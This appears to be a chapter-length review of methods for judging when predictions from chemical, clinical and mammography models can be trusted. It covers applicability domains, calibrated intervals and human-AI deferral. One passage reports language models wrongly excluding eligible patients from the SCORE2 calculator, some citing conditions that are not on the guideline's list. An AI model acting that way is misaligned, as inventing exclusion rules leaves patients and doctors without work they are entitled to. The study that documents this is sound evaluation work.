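Mahalanobis distance catches some compounds that simpler checks miss. Suppose two descriptors have a correlation of 0.9, as weight and fat-solubility might in some families of compounds. A molecule two standard deviations above the mean on both has D² = 4.2, well inside the limit of 8, but a molecule two above on one and two below on the other has D² = 80. If the toxicologist only checked the range of each descriptor separately, both molecules might pass.

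But this distance treats the training data as a single cloud around a mean. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training points that form a circle. A convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around all the points, includes the whole empty middle. Leverage does even worse, because the centre of the circle is the mean and so has the lowest leverage of any point.

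A nearest-neighbour check measures the distance to the closest training compound, or to the closest few, and needs no assumption about the overall shape. Its weakness is that a compound beside one isolated training example can look as familiar as one beside fifty. Kernel density estimation takes account of how many neighbours there are. Schultz and colleagues first put all descriptors on the same scale, then place a small hill over each training point and add the hills together. They define

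d = 1 − (density at the new point) / (highest density at any training point).

A new material at the most crowded spot has d = 0, and one with no training point within the width of a hill has d = 1.

| Check | Shape of the domain | Compound in the middle of a large, empty ring | Compound beside one isolated training compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | one ellipse around the mean | accepts | usually rejects |
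| Distance to the nearest neighbour | equal spheres around every training compound | rejects | accepts |
| Kernel density | any region that is dense enough | rejects | depends on the limit |

Density estimation assumes that the hills have a sensible width and that the same width suits every part of the data. The estimate also gets worse as the number of descriptors grows. When Schultz and colleagues went from 25 or 50 descriptors to as many as 1,000 in one data set, the score for separating reliable from unreliable predictions fell by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

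All these methods depend on how the chemist describes a molecule, since two molecules can be close together in one set of descriptors and far apart in another. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) compares four such descriptions and finds fingerprint distance only modestly useful for spotting unreliable predictions, though it needs little computation and chemists can calculate it before training any model. Chemists can also choose from the 11 domain checks in the software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026).

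### Does distance predict error?

In *ToxLens* (2026), a study of toxicity models, predictions were on average more accurate for molecules that resembled the training data. The study sorted test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the closest training molecule. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.77 in the least similar group and 0.86 in the most similar. The average calibration error was also higher in the least similar group, at 0.13 compared with 0.08 in the most similar.

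The averages hide large differences between kinds of toxicity. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 as similarity increased for one test of binding to the oestrogen receptor, but varied only modestly for the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. A single distance limit would be either too loose for the first test or needlessly strict for the second.

Being close to the training data doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for an individual molecule either. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) discusses activity cliffs, where molecules with very similar structures have very different properties, and cites earlier findings that models are least accurate there. A molecule whose properties differ sharply from those of its nearest training neighbour in this way will still pass any distance check.

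The opposite mistake is to reject predictions that would have been good. A strong model may have learned a relationship that holds well beyond its training compounds, and a limit drawn close to those compounds would then reject many useful predictions. An AUROC of 0.77 for the least familiar molecules is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Schultz and colleagues tested limits for a model of how impurities move through metals, using chemical groups of materials that they considered trustworthy or untrustworthy for the model. To ensure that 95% of accepted materials came from trustworthy groups, they had to set the limit at d = 0.45, which accepted only 20% of the trustworthy materials. This doesn't prove that the model would have been accurate for the other 80%, since many of them had no measured value to compare with.

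In a search for new molecules, the rejected cases may be the valuable ones. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) used one model to invent candidate fragrance molecules and another to score them. Of 18,992 candidates that scored above 0.99, 93.0% were inside the domain at the loosest limit, 68.5% at a stricter one and 55.7% at the strictest. The filter tended to keep the least novel candidates, because molecules built on unfamiliar frameworks are by definition far from the training data. But for the 7% outside even the loosest limit, as for the applicant with $500,000, a high score is no reason to trust the prediction.

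More training data does not necessarily make distance irrelevant. *QT-Net* (2026), which tests models of atomic and molecular properties, found that error increased with distance from the training set in every configuration. Molecules containing rare kinds of atoms had 1.3 to 1.4 times the error of the others with 160 training molecules, and 1.8 to 1.9 times with the full training set, on the same test sets. The absolute error for rare atoms may still have fallen, but improvement on familiar molecules was a poor guide to improvement on unfamiliar ones.

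### Setting the limit from observed error

To avoid wasting usable predictions, it is sensible to keep the distance measure and choose the limit by looking at errors. Suppose a toxicologist can accept a typical error of 0.5. She tests the model on compounds kept out of training, sorts them by distance into five groups, and finds typical errors of 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.90, from the nearest group to the farthest. She should set the limit after the fourth group, because a more cautious limit after the second would discard two groups of usable predictions.

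Schultz and colleagues do this systematically. They leave out random fifths of the data, and whole clusters of similar materials, so that the tests include unfamiliar cases. They pool the predictions for the omitted materials, divide them into ten groups by d, and compare each group's error with the error of a naive model that always predicts the average. Groups where the real model does better count as inside the domain. They choose the limit on d that best separates these groups from the rest, as measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted cases that are inside the domain) with recall (the share of cases inside the domain that are accepted).

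They tried this on four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, using four types of model on each. The limit separated the groups perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. This result is weaker than it sounds because there were only ten groups and the researchers chose the limit using those same groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting.

Their results for individual predictions are more informative and more mixed. F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but a limit that accepts every prediction can reach that score. For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on superconductors, 62% of predictions met the standard. The chosen limit had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1.00, so it filtered out practically nothing, yet its F1 was 0.77. The same pattern appears in seven of the 20 combinations. For a random forest on the impurity data, however,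 the limit raised the share of acceptable predictions from 57% to 96% and kept 89% of the acceptable ones. Schultz and colleagues advise users to choose a different limit when precision is too low.

In 18 of the 20 combinations, the best limit also rounded to 1.00. Since d reaches 1 only where no training point is nearby, the density method was often close to a simple nearest-neighbour rule.

Beating a naive model is a low standard for many purposes, and the domain shrinks when the user requires smaller errors. On the synthetic data, Schultz and colleagues cut the acceptable error to a quarter of its original value, and the best limit moved from 1.00 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.73. When they cut the acceptable error to a hundredth of the original, precision fell to 0.19. A model's applicability domain therefore depends on how much error the user will tolerate. *Machine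 Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method to 33 properties and assesses every prediction twice, once for the model's accuracy and once for its error bars.

Observed error can't always show where to set the limit. The most distant group may contain only a handful of compounds, so its average error may be low by chance. No error has been observed past the furthest measured compound, so a toxicologist who extends the limit beyond it is back to the original problem of relying on the model's form.

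### Can the model's own uncertainty replace the domain?

Instead of measuring distance, a chemist could check whether several versions of a model agree. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) compared this approach with distance measures in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*. They wanted to judge predictions of vaccine yield at the drug company GSK, but tested the methods on public data about house prices, building energy, abalone and wine. They ranked the cases in each test set from most to least trusted and recorded what share they could accept before the running average error passed a fixed limit.

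The best measure was the spread of predictions across an ensemble (many copies of a model trained on different samples of the data), with an average share of 62%. Leverage averaged 48%, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour averaged 46%. The distance measures varied widely between datasets. Leverage had a share of 68% on Californian house prices and 27% on building energy, while a measure based on the angle between cases had 5% on house prices and 62% on building energy. Some averages in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, one by a factor of two, but the ensemble ranks first in both.

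The test cases came from the same data sets as the training cases, so this comparison mainly shows which measure best ranks fairly ordinary cases. Agreement among the trees in a random forest is weaker evidence for compounds far from the training data. Beyond the range of that data, each tree keeps returning the value from its outermost branch, so the trees' disagreement stops growing as compounds get farther away.

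In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (2026), Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson tested whether a domain check is still useful when each prediction already has a calibrated uncertainty estimate. They used conformal prediction for numerical properties and a related method, Venn-ABERS, for probabilities. Their test molecules included some reported later than the training set and some from separate structural clusters. In most cases, a nearest-neighbour check based only on structure identified molecules whose uncertainty estimates were less reliable on average.

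Hosni and colleagues found that, outside the domain, the intervals and probabilities themselves tended to fit the observed results less well. This is a worse problem than low accuracy, because a chemist could still safely use the intervals if they widened to match the less accurate predictions. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, and a molecule from a new family breaks that assumption. The domain check helps a chemist decide whether to consider the interval at all.

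### Compounds outside the domain

The OECD framework advises regulators to disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the model's domain unless there is a valid justification for using it. For example, a regulator may need a number for a substance that no laboratory can test. The regulator then uses the prediction and records its weakness. For a substance near the boundary, the decision depends on further evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances with reliable measurements.

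The international guideline ICH M7 requires two models of different types to predict whether a drug impurity causes mutations. According to the British Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), companies and regulators deal with an out-of-domain result by asking an expert, running another model, testing the impurity, controlling how much of it gets into the drug, or doing nothing further. The committee warns that treating every such result as positive, though cautious, could cause unnecessary costs and delays.

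The committee recommends thorough expert review and cites Jayesekara and colleagues (2021), in which such reviews overturned 75% of out-of-domain results. That figure counts how often experts reached a conclusion where the software had not, whether or not they were right. ICH M7 is also fairly lenient about these impurities, on the grounds that chemists understand which structures react with DNA and that a dangerous one is unlikely to fall outside the models' domain. This argument is much weaker for kinds of toxicity whose mechanisms are poorly understood.

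*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses the density method to give candidates outside the domain lower priority for expensive calculations. This saves money if the predictions are bad, but then nobody finds out whether they were. Measuring a few of the rejected candidates would show whether the limit is too strict. The OECD framework allows a prediction for a substance formally outside the domain to become more credible if new data show that the model performs well on similar substances.

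A regulator may be unable to decide about a substance even when its structure is familiar. The framework describes a substance with a predicted water solubility of 0.09 mg/L, high uncertainty and a regulatory threshold of 0.10 mg/L. No domain check can resolve that case, because the interval around the prediction is too wide.

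## Heart and liver risk calculators: a band around one person's score

Many doctors decide on tests and treatment with risk calculators, which turn facts about a patient into a probability of disease or death. Doctors often see scores whose range of uncertainty includes the threshold for acting, as with the solubility prediction at 0.09 mg/L. An interval around the score can show that a patient's result is too uncertain to act on. But designers calculate these intervals in several ways, and an interval that reflects one source of uncertainty may ignore all the others.

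### Missing entries in Finland's health records

Finland's national record system, Kanta, receives data from nearly all of the country's health-care providers. Männikkö, Tommola and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Evaluation and Liver Disease Risk Prediction*, tested whether these records contain enough information to calculate the CLivD score automatically. The score estimates a person's ten-year risk of severe liver disease from age, sex, smoking, weekly alcohol consumption, diabetes and waist-hip ratio. A second version adds a blood test for the liver enzyme GGT.

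Among 96,200 people, only seven had a structured entry for smoking, and nobody had one for alcohol or waist-hip ratio. Männikkö and colleagues therefore calculated a minimum and a maximum risk for each person. For the minimum, they filled in missing inputs as if the person were a non-smoker who never drinks and has a waist-hip ratio of 0.7. For the maximum, they assumed a smoker who has 49 drinks a week and a ratio of 1.3. The score that complete data would give lies between the two, provided that the score rises with each missing input and the true values lie within the assumed ranges.

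Their cutoffs put a person at low risk if the maximum is below 5%, at high risk if the minimum is at least 10%, and at moderate risk if the minimum is between 5% and 10%. If the minimum is below 5% and the maximum above 10%, the category is "not specified".

In an invented formula, each extra 0.1 of waist-hip ratio multiplies the risk by 1.6. At a ratio of 0.7, the formula gives a risk of 0.2% for a 45-year-old woman who drinks little and 1.5% for a 62-year-old man who smokes and drinks.

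| Person | Known waist-hip ratio | Minimum risk | Maximum risk | Category under the published cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | none | 0.2% | 3.4% | low |
| Man | none | 1.5% | 25.2% | not specified |
| Man | between 0.9 and 1.0 | 3.8% | 6.1% | no category fits |
| Man | between 1.0 and 1.2 | 6.1% | 15.7% | moderate |

The woman's interval lies entirely below 5%, so nobody needs to measure her waist. The man's first interval crosses both cutoffs, so his doctor needs more information. The last two rows show two problems with the cutoffs. The cutoffs leave out anyone whose minimum is below 5% and whose maximum is between 5% and 10%. They also label the man "moderate" when his risk could be 15.7%, so "at least moderate" would be more accurate.

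Before calculating any risks, the researchers excluded people for whom the score might not work. They left out people outside the 40-to-70 age range, people who already had liver disease or chronic viral hepatitis, and former drinkers who now abstain. Former drinkers would enter the formula with zero drinks a week, which could make someone who quit because of liver damage look safe. These exclusions removed 44,925 people, mostly because of age, and left 51,275.

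| Data used | Low | Moderate | High | No category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured entries only | 33 | 308 | 0 | 50,934 (99%) |
| Plus diagnoses and free text | 18,895 (37%) | 2,125 (4%) | 0 | 30,255 (59%) |

The method could rule out high risk, but it could not identify anyone at high risk, which is the main purpose of the score. This was because every minimum used a ratio of 0.7, and no combination of the other inputs could raise that minimum to 10%.

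Many of the 2,125 people in the moderate category may be at high risk. Their minimum risk was above 5% even with an assumed waist-hip ratio of 0.7, and the average Finnish man has a ratio of 0.96. In the invented formula, moving from 0.7 to 0.96 raises a risk of 5.5% to 19%. Männikkö and colleagues conclude that their 4% of people at moderate risk matches the roughly 3% in the original CLivD research. But the original research used known waist-hip ratios, so its moderate category doesn't mean the same thing as theirs.

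To see how much a waist measurement would help, the researchers added random waist ratios, based on national averages, to 10% of the documents. They could then place 75% of people in a category. Because the ratios were random, this shows how many intervals would become narrow enough, but not how many people would end up in the right category. Sorting the ratios into three broad groups narrowed the intervals almost as much as using exact values, so a patient might only have to pick the picture that looks most like them.

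Filling gaps with approximations carries its own risk. The researchers assigned 23 drinks a week to men diagnosed with alcohol abuse and 12 to women with the same diagnosis, and they searched doctors' notes for keywords. They mention a note that a person smoked ten years ago, which is hard to classify without context. According to *Associations of CLivD score with dementia, cardiovascular disease, cancer, and mortality*, the score groups former smokers with people who have never smoked. If the keyword search counts this person as a smoker, both ends of the interval move up, and the correct score may lie outside it.

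An interval from missing data also ignores errors in the score itself. When a GGT result was missing, the researchers switched to the version of the score without GGT, so the missing result didn't widen the interval. That version can be much worse at ranking people by risk. *Prediction of major liver-related events in the population using prognostic models* reports that its AUROC was 0.65 in a Copenhagen study, compared with 0.78 for the version with GGT. If every other input is known, the interval has zero width with either version.

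### A second opinion from another model

A second model can expose some of the errors that remain when the data are complete. The GRACE score estimates a patient's risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) compares it with a second estimate that requires only summary statistics of the original training data. This is useful because hospitals that use a risk score rarely have access to the patient records behind it.

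The researchers fitted one multivariate normal distribution to the patients who died and another to those who survived. They drew at least a million artificial patients from each distribution, gave each a GRACE score, and counted how common every score was in the two groups. Write ŷ for a real patient's score, expressed as a probability, β for how many times more common that score is among the artificial deaths, and π for the share of training patients who died. Bayes' rule then gives a second estimate,

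q = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π),

and the unreliability is U = |q − ŷ|. Suppose a score of 0.40 is four times as common among the artificial deaths. With π = 0.075, q is 0.245 and U is 0.155. This patient would be among the least reliable 1%, where U was above 0.11.

In that 1%, the GRACE score underestimated the risk of death and was much worse at ranking patients by risk than in the other 99%. According to *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, the score's performance for these patients was "close to random guessing", and doctors should not use it for them.

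The formula for U uses nothing about the patient except the GRACE score, so two patients with the same score always have the same U, however different they are. The method therefore amounts to a review zone on the score, as intervals of equal width do. This weakens the evidence from ranking, because if the flagged patients all have similar scores, those scores can't rank them well, even if each one is accurate. The underestimated risk is more convincing evidence of a problem, but the tiny p-values are not, because they come from 100 overlapping samples of the same test patients.

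Myers and colleagues also tried a distance-based alternative called the trust score, but the model's average error and its ability to rank patients by risk were about the same for the least trusted 1% as for everyone else. When they tested their own method on a second model, which predicts the risk of stroke in hospital, it again found a group of patients that the model ranked less accurately, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients in that dataset had a stroke.

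A low U is not evidence that a score is right. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the two models can agree on a poor estimate if a patient's characteristics barely distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

### When six models agree and are wrong

Hospitals can use the same idea to monitor commercial software they cannot inspect. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, studied an FDA-cleared product that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans. They trained five neural networks for the same task on 18,370 public scans, then counted how many of the five agreed with the product on each of 2,919 other scans.

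| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was wrong on 20% of all scans, so full agreement was a useful sign. But 138 of its errors, almost a quarter, came with full agreement. The paper labels 117 of these "negative", which must refer to the product's answer, because only then do the paper's figures match the 1,315 scans that actually showed bleeding. The product and all five networks therefore missed 117 bleeds, the more dangerous kind of error, and about 12% of unanimous all-clears were wrong.

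The test set had far more bleeds than a typical outpatient clinic. If only 5% of scans showed a bleed and the networks behaved the same way, about 0.9% of unanimous all-clears would be wrong.

Models trained on the same data can agree because they learned the same mistakes. Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the vendor had trained its product on the same public scans. When they monitored an open-source model, they trained it on half the scans and the five networks on the other half. Splitting the scans makes the networks a more independent check, but it can't help with a bleed too faint for any model to detect. Fang and colleagues warn that a unanimous mistake could give doctors false confidence.

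The monitor also depends on how much disagreement triggers a closer look. The researchers flagged a reported bleed if no more than two networks agreed with it, but an all-clear only if all five disagreed, so an all-clear contradicted by four networks would keep its ordinary level of confidence. They chose these limits using radiologists' judgment and the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, so that flagged answers would be significantly less accurate than the product's answers overall.

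Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. It also notes that flawed inputs and poor image quality can undermine a product, and that measuring uncertainty covers only part of the problem. A badly taken scan, for example, might mislead all six models in the same way.

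### The range across nearly equal models

The result of checking a score against one or five other models depends on which models the designer built. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) considered every model of a given type that performs almost as well as the best one. They define a person's viable prediction range as the range from the lowest to the highest score these models would give that person.

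In one illustration, two models give the same yes-or-no answer for every case and have almost the same accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. For one person, the first model gives a risk of 9.3% and the second gives 40.0%. Under the Finnish cutoffs, the first score is moderate risk and the second is high risk.

The researchers find a person's range by retraining the model repeatedly. Each time, they force that person's score to a chosen value, such as 20%, and check whether the model still performs almost as well overall. If it does, that value is within the range.

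They then counted how many people had a score that could move by at least 20 percentage points while the model's overall loss stayed within a 1% tolerance. They also calculated the largest share of people whose scores could move that far if an organisation switched to a single competing model.

| Dataset | Some competing model moves the score by 20 points | One competing model moves the score by 20 points |
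|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 35.3% | at most 3.6% |
| Arrest | 51.4% | at most 5.4% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | at most 1.2% |

The apnoea figures seem to conflict because nearly every patient has some competing model that gives a very different score, but each such model does this for only a small group of patients. The viable range is therefore a worst case, like assuming a waist-hip ratio of 1.3 for everyone whose ratio is missing. A clinic that referred every patient whose score could move by 20 points would refer almost everybody.

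It would also refer some groups more often than others. In predictions of rearrest, the score could move this far for 98% of Hispanic people, 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found in synthetic data that this problem affects minority groups more when their outcomes follow a different pattern from the majority's, because making the model more accurate for one group makes it less accurate for the other.

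The range can still fail to flag unfamiliar cases. In the synthetic data, the choice of model affected unusual cases less when they were far from the dividing line between the classes than when they were near it. The mortgage applicant with $500,000 in savings is far from that line. If every competing model extends the same downward trend, they all give that applicant a risk close to zero, and the range is narrow. The range reflects the choice among models of one type, which may all share the same wrong assumption.

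### How well does the calibration set pin down a score?

Even when a hospital has settled on one model and has complete data, it has to estimate from a finite calibration set how often patients with a given score develop the disease. Venn-Abers intervals reflect the uncertainty in that estimate. Vovk and Petej introduced them in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), and Hosni and colleagues used them for the toxicity probabilities described earlier.

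The method uses isotonic regression, which converts raw scores into probabilities by fitting a step function that never goes down as the score rises. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so the method tries both possibilities:

1. Add the patient to the calibration set as someone who stays healthy, fit the step function, and read off the patient's probability, p₀.
2. Add the patient as someone who develops the disease, fit the function again, and read off p₁.

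The interval runs from p₀ to p₁. Suppose 24 calibration patients have the same raw score as the new patient, two of them developed the disease, and the neighbouring steps are far enough away not to matter. Then p₀ is 2/25, or 8%, and p₁ is 3/25, or 12%, so the interval crosses a cutoff of 10%. With 249 such patients and 20 cases, it would run from 20/250 to 21/250, or from 8% to 8.4%, and would stay below the cutoff.

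*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that the interval generally narrows quickly as the calibration set grows, eventually to a single probability. A wide interval therefore shows a shortage of calibration data near that score. Collecting more cases can fix the shortage but can't supply a missing waist measurement.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval contains a *calibrated* prediction. One of the two fits used the patient's real outcome, so under exchangeability that fit treats the patient like any other calibration case, and its probability is calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which fit it is, so the method reports both probabilities. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) overstates the guarantee by saying that the interval is certain to contain the true probability if the cases are independent and come from the same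 distribution.

This guarantee still covers groups, not individuals, so the one risky mortgage applicant among the 1,000 with a score of 0.01 would have the same narrow interval as the other 999.

Many users reduce the interval to a single number, for which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* gives the formula

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For the interval from 8% to 12%, the formula gives 11.5% because it pulls the estimate towards one half. A program that compares only this number with the 10% cutoff would classify the patient as high risk. But the interval includes values on both sides of the cutoff, so the calibration data don't establish whether the patient is high risk.

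Some designers use the intervals even where the proof doesn't strictly apply. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of software that predicts when drivers will change lanes, acknowledges this and still treats a wide interval as a sign of uncertainty. This may be reasonable for ranking cases for review, but the designer then has to test the intervals on new data, because the proof no longer guarantees them.

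Whether a patient gets a referral can depend on the kind of interval used. A patient with complete data might have a missing-data interval of zero width at 8%, a Venn-Abers interval from 8% to 8.4%, and a viable range from 4% to 15%. Only the last crosses the 10% cutoff. A hospital that reports an interval should therefore say which kind of uncertainty the interval covers.

### Does the calculator apply at all?

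An interval around a score is of little use if the calculator was not designed for the patient. SCORE2, a European calculator, estimates the risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. Under the 2021 guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology, doctors use it for people aged 40 to 69 without certain conditions. They assign patients with existing cardiovascular disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or familial hypercholesterolaemia (inherited high cholesterol) directly to a risk category. These eligibility rules serve the same purpose as a reference band, but experts base them on medical knowledge rather than on distances between cases.

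Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, tested whether eleven language models could apply these rules. They wrote 30 fictional patient notes in Portuguese and English. Twenty patients were eligible for SCORE2, and ten had one of the four conditions. The prompt left out the detailed rules, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

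A missed exception means a model used SCORE2 for a patient who should have gone directly to a category. These errors were uncommon except with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made them in 3 of 20 answers (15.0%). A false exception means a model wrongly excluded an eligible patient from SCORE2. The false exception rate was 0% for four models, 27.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 32.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

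The reassuring result about missed exceptions rests on few cases. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash ran from 0% to 38.5%. Even a model that handled all ten exceptions correctly could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic the reactor engineers used, a hospital would need to test a model on 59 different exceptions without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them.

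False exceptions are safer for the individual patient, but a model that refuses more than half of eligible patients saves doctors little work. Six of the models sometimes justified a refusal with a condition that isn't on the guideline's list. Putting the list in the prompt might reduce these errors, though the study did not test this.

The models extracted the standard risk factors from the notes almost perfectly, but on the eligible patients, their final risk categories had an agreement with the experts of only 0.15 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Ferreira Santos and colleagues entered the extracted values into a spreadsheet that calculated SCORE2 and applied the cutoffs, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. They recommend using language models to extract information and ordinary software to calculate the risk. Ordinary software could also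 apply the eligibility rules, but the spreadsheet test included only eligible patients, so it did not cover this.

GPT-5 gave no category in four answers where the note didn't say whether the patient smoked. A more useful response, suggested by the Finnish method, would be to run the calculator once for a smoker and once for a non-smoker. The missing fact matters only if the two results fall in different categories, in which case the doctor knows to ask whether the patient smokes.

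## Mammography and tuberculosis software: where to put the edges of the review zone

Most screening images show no disease, so screening programmes would like software to settle the clear cases and leave the rest to people. This requires a review zone between two thresholds. Below the rule-out threshold, the software's "healthy" result is final. Above the rule-in threshold, the patient goes on to further tests without a radiologist's opinion. A radiologist looks at the images that score in between, because the programme can't resolve the uncertainty by asking the patient a question, as a doctor can when a risk score depends on whether the patient smokes.

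The cost rule from the first section can set both edges of the review zone, but it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, and radiologists miss many cancers. A hospital can account for this by measuring whether its radiologists do better than the software at each score. Or it can ignore their performance and decide how reliable the automated answers must be.

### Learning the edges from past readings

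In 2023, Google DeepMind and Google Research published CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an add-on for diagnostic software that a hospital cannot modify. As Dvijotham and Cemgil explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's conclusion, and whether the patient had the disease, for example according to a biopsy. It doesn't need the images.

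On its own, the software labels a case "healthy" if the score is below a fixed operating point and "disease" if it is above, so referring a case to a clinician changes the result only if the clinician disagrees. Below the operating point, referral detects the cancers that clinicians would catch but also adds their false alarms. Above it, referral removes the false alarms that clinicians would clear but also loses the cancers they would miss.

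Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, turn this comparison into an "advantage function". The hospital first chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system flags. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to specificity, the share of healthy people that it clears. For a score z below the operating point, the advantage of referral is then

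A(z) = λ d⁺(z) − (1 − λ) h⁺(z),

and for a score above it,

A(z) = (1 − λ) h⁻(z) − λ d⁻(z).

Here d⁺(z) is how often diseased patients score z and the clinician flags them, and d⁻(z) is how often they score z and the clinician clears them. The two h terms are the same frequencies for healthy people. The system refers a case when A(z) is positive.

Suppose a clinic has records of 200 cancers and 10,000 healthy women, its software has an operating point of 0.5, and λ is 0.5. Each cancer is 1/200 of the total, and each false alarm is 1/10,000 of the healthy women, so one cancer counts as much as 50 false alarms.

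| Score | Cancers the reader catches / misses | Healthy women the reader flags / clears | Software's answer | Advantage of referral, in false alarms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 / 18 | 250 / 7,000 | healthy | 2 × 50 − 250 = −150 | automate |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 25 / 10 | 300 / 1,700 | healthy | 25 × 50 − 300 = +950 | refer |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 45 / 8 | 150 / 550 | cancer | 550 − 8 × 50 = +150 | refer |
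| 0.8 to 1 | 80 / 12 | 20 / 30 | cancer | 30 − 12 × 50 = −570 | automate |

The software alone would catch 145 cancers with 750 false alarms, and the readers alone would catch 152 with 720. With a review zone from 0.2 to 0.8, the clinic catches 162 cancers with 500 false alarms, and readers see 27% of the cases. The combination is better than either alone because readers and software make different mistakes at different scores.

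Real data sets have too few cancers to draw such a table in fine detail. An older method, threshold search, tries many pairs of edges and keeps the pair that would have worked best on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that many pairs often tie. For example, if no past case scored between 0.75 and 0.85, every upper edge in that range gives the same result on past cases, so the method gives no basis for choosing one. CoDoC smooths the data by placing a small hill over each past case, much as the density method for chemical compounds does. The smoothed advantage crosses zero at specific scores, which become the edges. The developers choose the width of the hills by testing on cases they set aside. With large data sets, smoothing and threshold search gave nearly identical results. Smoothing did better on an American data set with only 26 cancers for tuning.

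### British mammograms, read again by computer

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), most other countries use double reading, in which two readers review each mammogram and an arbitration panel considers their disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

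| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, referring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, referring to a single reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The headline result was that CoDoC with double reading had 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, with the same false-negative rate and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure follows from readings falling from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The 25% figure is harder to reproduce. In the 2022 preprint, the false-positive rate falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about 20%. Recalls for further tests also fall, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. About 11 of the recalled women have cancer in either case, which again implies about 20% fewer false positives.

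Dvijotham and Cemgil write that CoDoC achieved its reduction "without missing any true positives". This can only mean that CoDoC caught about as many cancers as double reading did. At a sensitivity of 68.3%, it missed about 131 of the 414 cancers, though many of these may not have been visible on a mammogram taken up to 39 months before the diagnosis. Even with equal totals, the two methods may have caught cancers in different women.

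The preprint makes a stronger claim about referral to a single reader, which it describes as more accurate than double reading with only 15% of one reader's workload. But in the table, this version catches about 13 fewer cancers than double reading and raises about 100 fewer false alarms. The researchers counted a sensitivity as "non-inferior" if it was no more than 5 percentage points lower, which here means about 21 cancers. A programme could reasonably accept fewer detections to save so much of readers' time, but it should do so knowingly.

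CoDoC can also be set to favour sensitivity. At another setting, with referral to double reading, it detected 71.0% of cancers. It found about 14 more cancers than double reading alone, but produced about 250 more false alarms.

To check whether the edges depended on particular readers, the researchers tested CoDoC with readers whose opinions had played no part in the tuning. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both in every case. For women over 70, the software alone had a much lower specificity than the readers. CoDoC had no information about age, but it referred more of these women and recovered much of the loss, though it did not do better than the readers. The researchers then tested the software at an American centre, where it performed worse than in Britain, and tuned only the referral rule on local cases. The combination had a specificity 3.2 points higher than the local radiologists',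 at a similar sensitivity and with 55% fewer readings.

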